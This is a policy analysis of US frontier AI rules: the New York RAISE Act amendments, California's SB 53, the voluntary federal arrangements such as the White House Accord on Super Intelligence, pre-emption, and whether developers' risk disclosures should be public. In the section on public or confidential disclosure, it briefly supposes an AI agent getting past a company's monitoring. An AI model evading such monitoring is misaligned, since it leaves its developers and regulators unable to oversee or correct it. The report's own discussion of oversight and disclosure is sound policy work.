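The main changes to New York's RAISE Act came from Governor Kathy Hochul, who objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. They also replaced a test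 based on training costs above $100 million with one based on revenue, and cut maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul listed among the agreed terms in the memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

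### Voluntary federal arrangements

At the federal level, companies have made promises but have no comparable duties. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for government examination of frontier models before public release. Crowell & Moring see the order as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. The licence letters to Anthropic that month were a separate, compulsory measure.

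A system built around releases follows an irregular schedule. A company that launches four models a year might deal with officials as often as a quarterly rule would require, while one that keeps its best model in-house might not deal with them at all. Officials would also see each model only after most or all of its training was done.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agreed to use an independent external auditor. Both the internal team and the auditor report to an independent board committee in charge of oversight. According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord is voluntary and does not commit the companies to send those reports to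 the government.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually make their audits comparable. The law firm warns that these meetings could expose them to antitrust claims. Private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

The third arrangement is a report by officials. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials, to coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which makes the report due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The Force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Companies may tell it a good deal, but they have no apparent duty to give it training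 plans or compute figures. The Force is to produce only one report.

A developer could therefore now begin a run of 10^27 operations in the United States without telling any federal official, and would not break the order, the Accord or any duty connected with the Force.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could turn some of these promises into law. The FRONTIER Act, which was before Congress in October 2026, covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Their description does not make clear whether the bill would require regular reports to the government or override state law. The pending bill to renew the DPA would prolong BIS's power to survey developers.

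The administration has also tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 called for an AI Litigation Task Force, and the Justice Department announced on 9 January 2026 that it had set one up, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The firm expected challenges to the RAISE Act and other state laws. It noted that SB 53 makes companies disclose material they have traditionally kept internal, such as risk assessments and mitigation plans, which could strengthen a claim that the law violates the First Amendment. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or federal law.

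California and New York can each let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own requirement, even if that standard appears only in guidance. New York would still receive copies of the reports. Neither state's provision covers the internal-use summaries, so developers would have to keep sending those unless Congress overrode the state laws. If Congress did so without creating a similar duty, officials would lose what appear to be the only regular, mandatory reports in the United States on the risks of models still in internal use.

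For now, Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer and operate their most advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere. The trade bodies have partly got the single set of rules they wanted, but it includes New York's deadline and Illinois's audits.

### Public or confidential

California's legislators wanted publication partly because developers know more about their models' risks than anyone else. The expert group that Newsom appointed compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), supporting the bill, cites the group's view that transparency about assessments before release is vital. If developers publish descriptions of their tests, outside researchers can challenge weaknesses that a state official reading a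 confidential summary may miss.

Publication also lets readers compare companies, but SB 53 does little to make the comparison fair. The Assembly committee noted that existing model cards vary so widely in detail that some models can look safer than others when they are not. The law requires no common tests or format, and each developer defines its own risk thresholds. A reader can see whether two companies used outside evaluators but may not be able to tell whose model is more dangerous. Standard measures like those METR suggested to BIS would help more than extra reports.

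The Business Software Alliance warned that publishing risk assessments and mitigations could create a "roadmap for bad actors". Redaction addresses much of this concern, because a developer may remove trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The trade bodies would have preferred no duty to disclose such information at all, but readers would then have been unable to tell whether a developer had left something out as a precaution or for its own convenience.

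The expert group sensibly distinguished general details about risks, which companies can publish safely, from specific vulnerabilities, which they should disclose carefully and first to those who can fix them. By that test, companies should publish the results of a model's risk assessment, but details of how an agent got past a company's monitoring should stay confidential at least until the company has fixed the weakness.

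California's Office of Emergency Services receives both incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence, but SB 53 requires it to review only the incident reports. The law also lets the office share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention sharing the summaries. New York's office can share both with other government bodies. A federal agency that wanted to know about models in internal use might therefore learn more from New York than from California, although both states receive much the same summaries.

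The public will see only anonymous, combined versions of incident reports, published yearly starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are few frontier developers and the definition of an incident is narrow, a yearly report might cover one or two events, and anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which company each involved.
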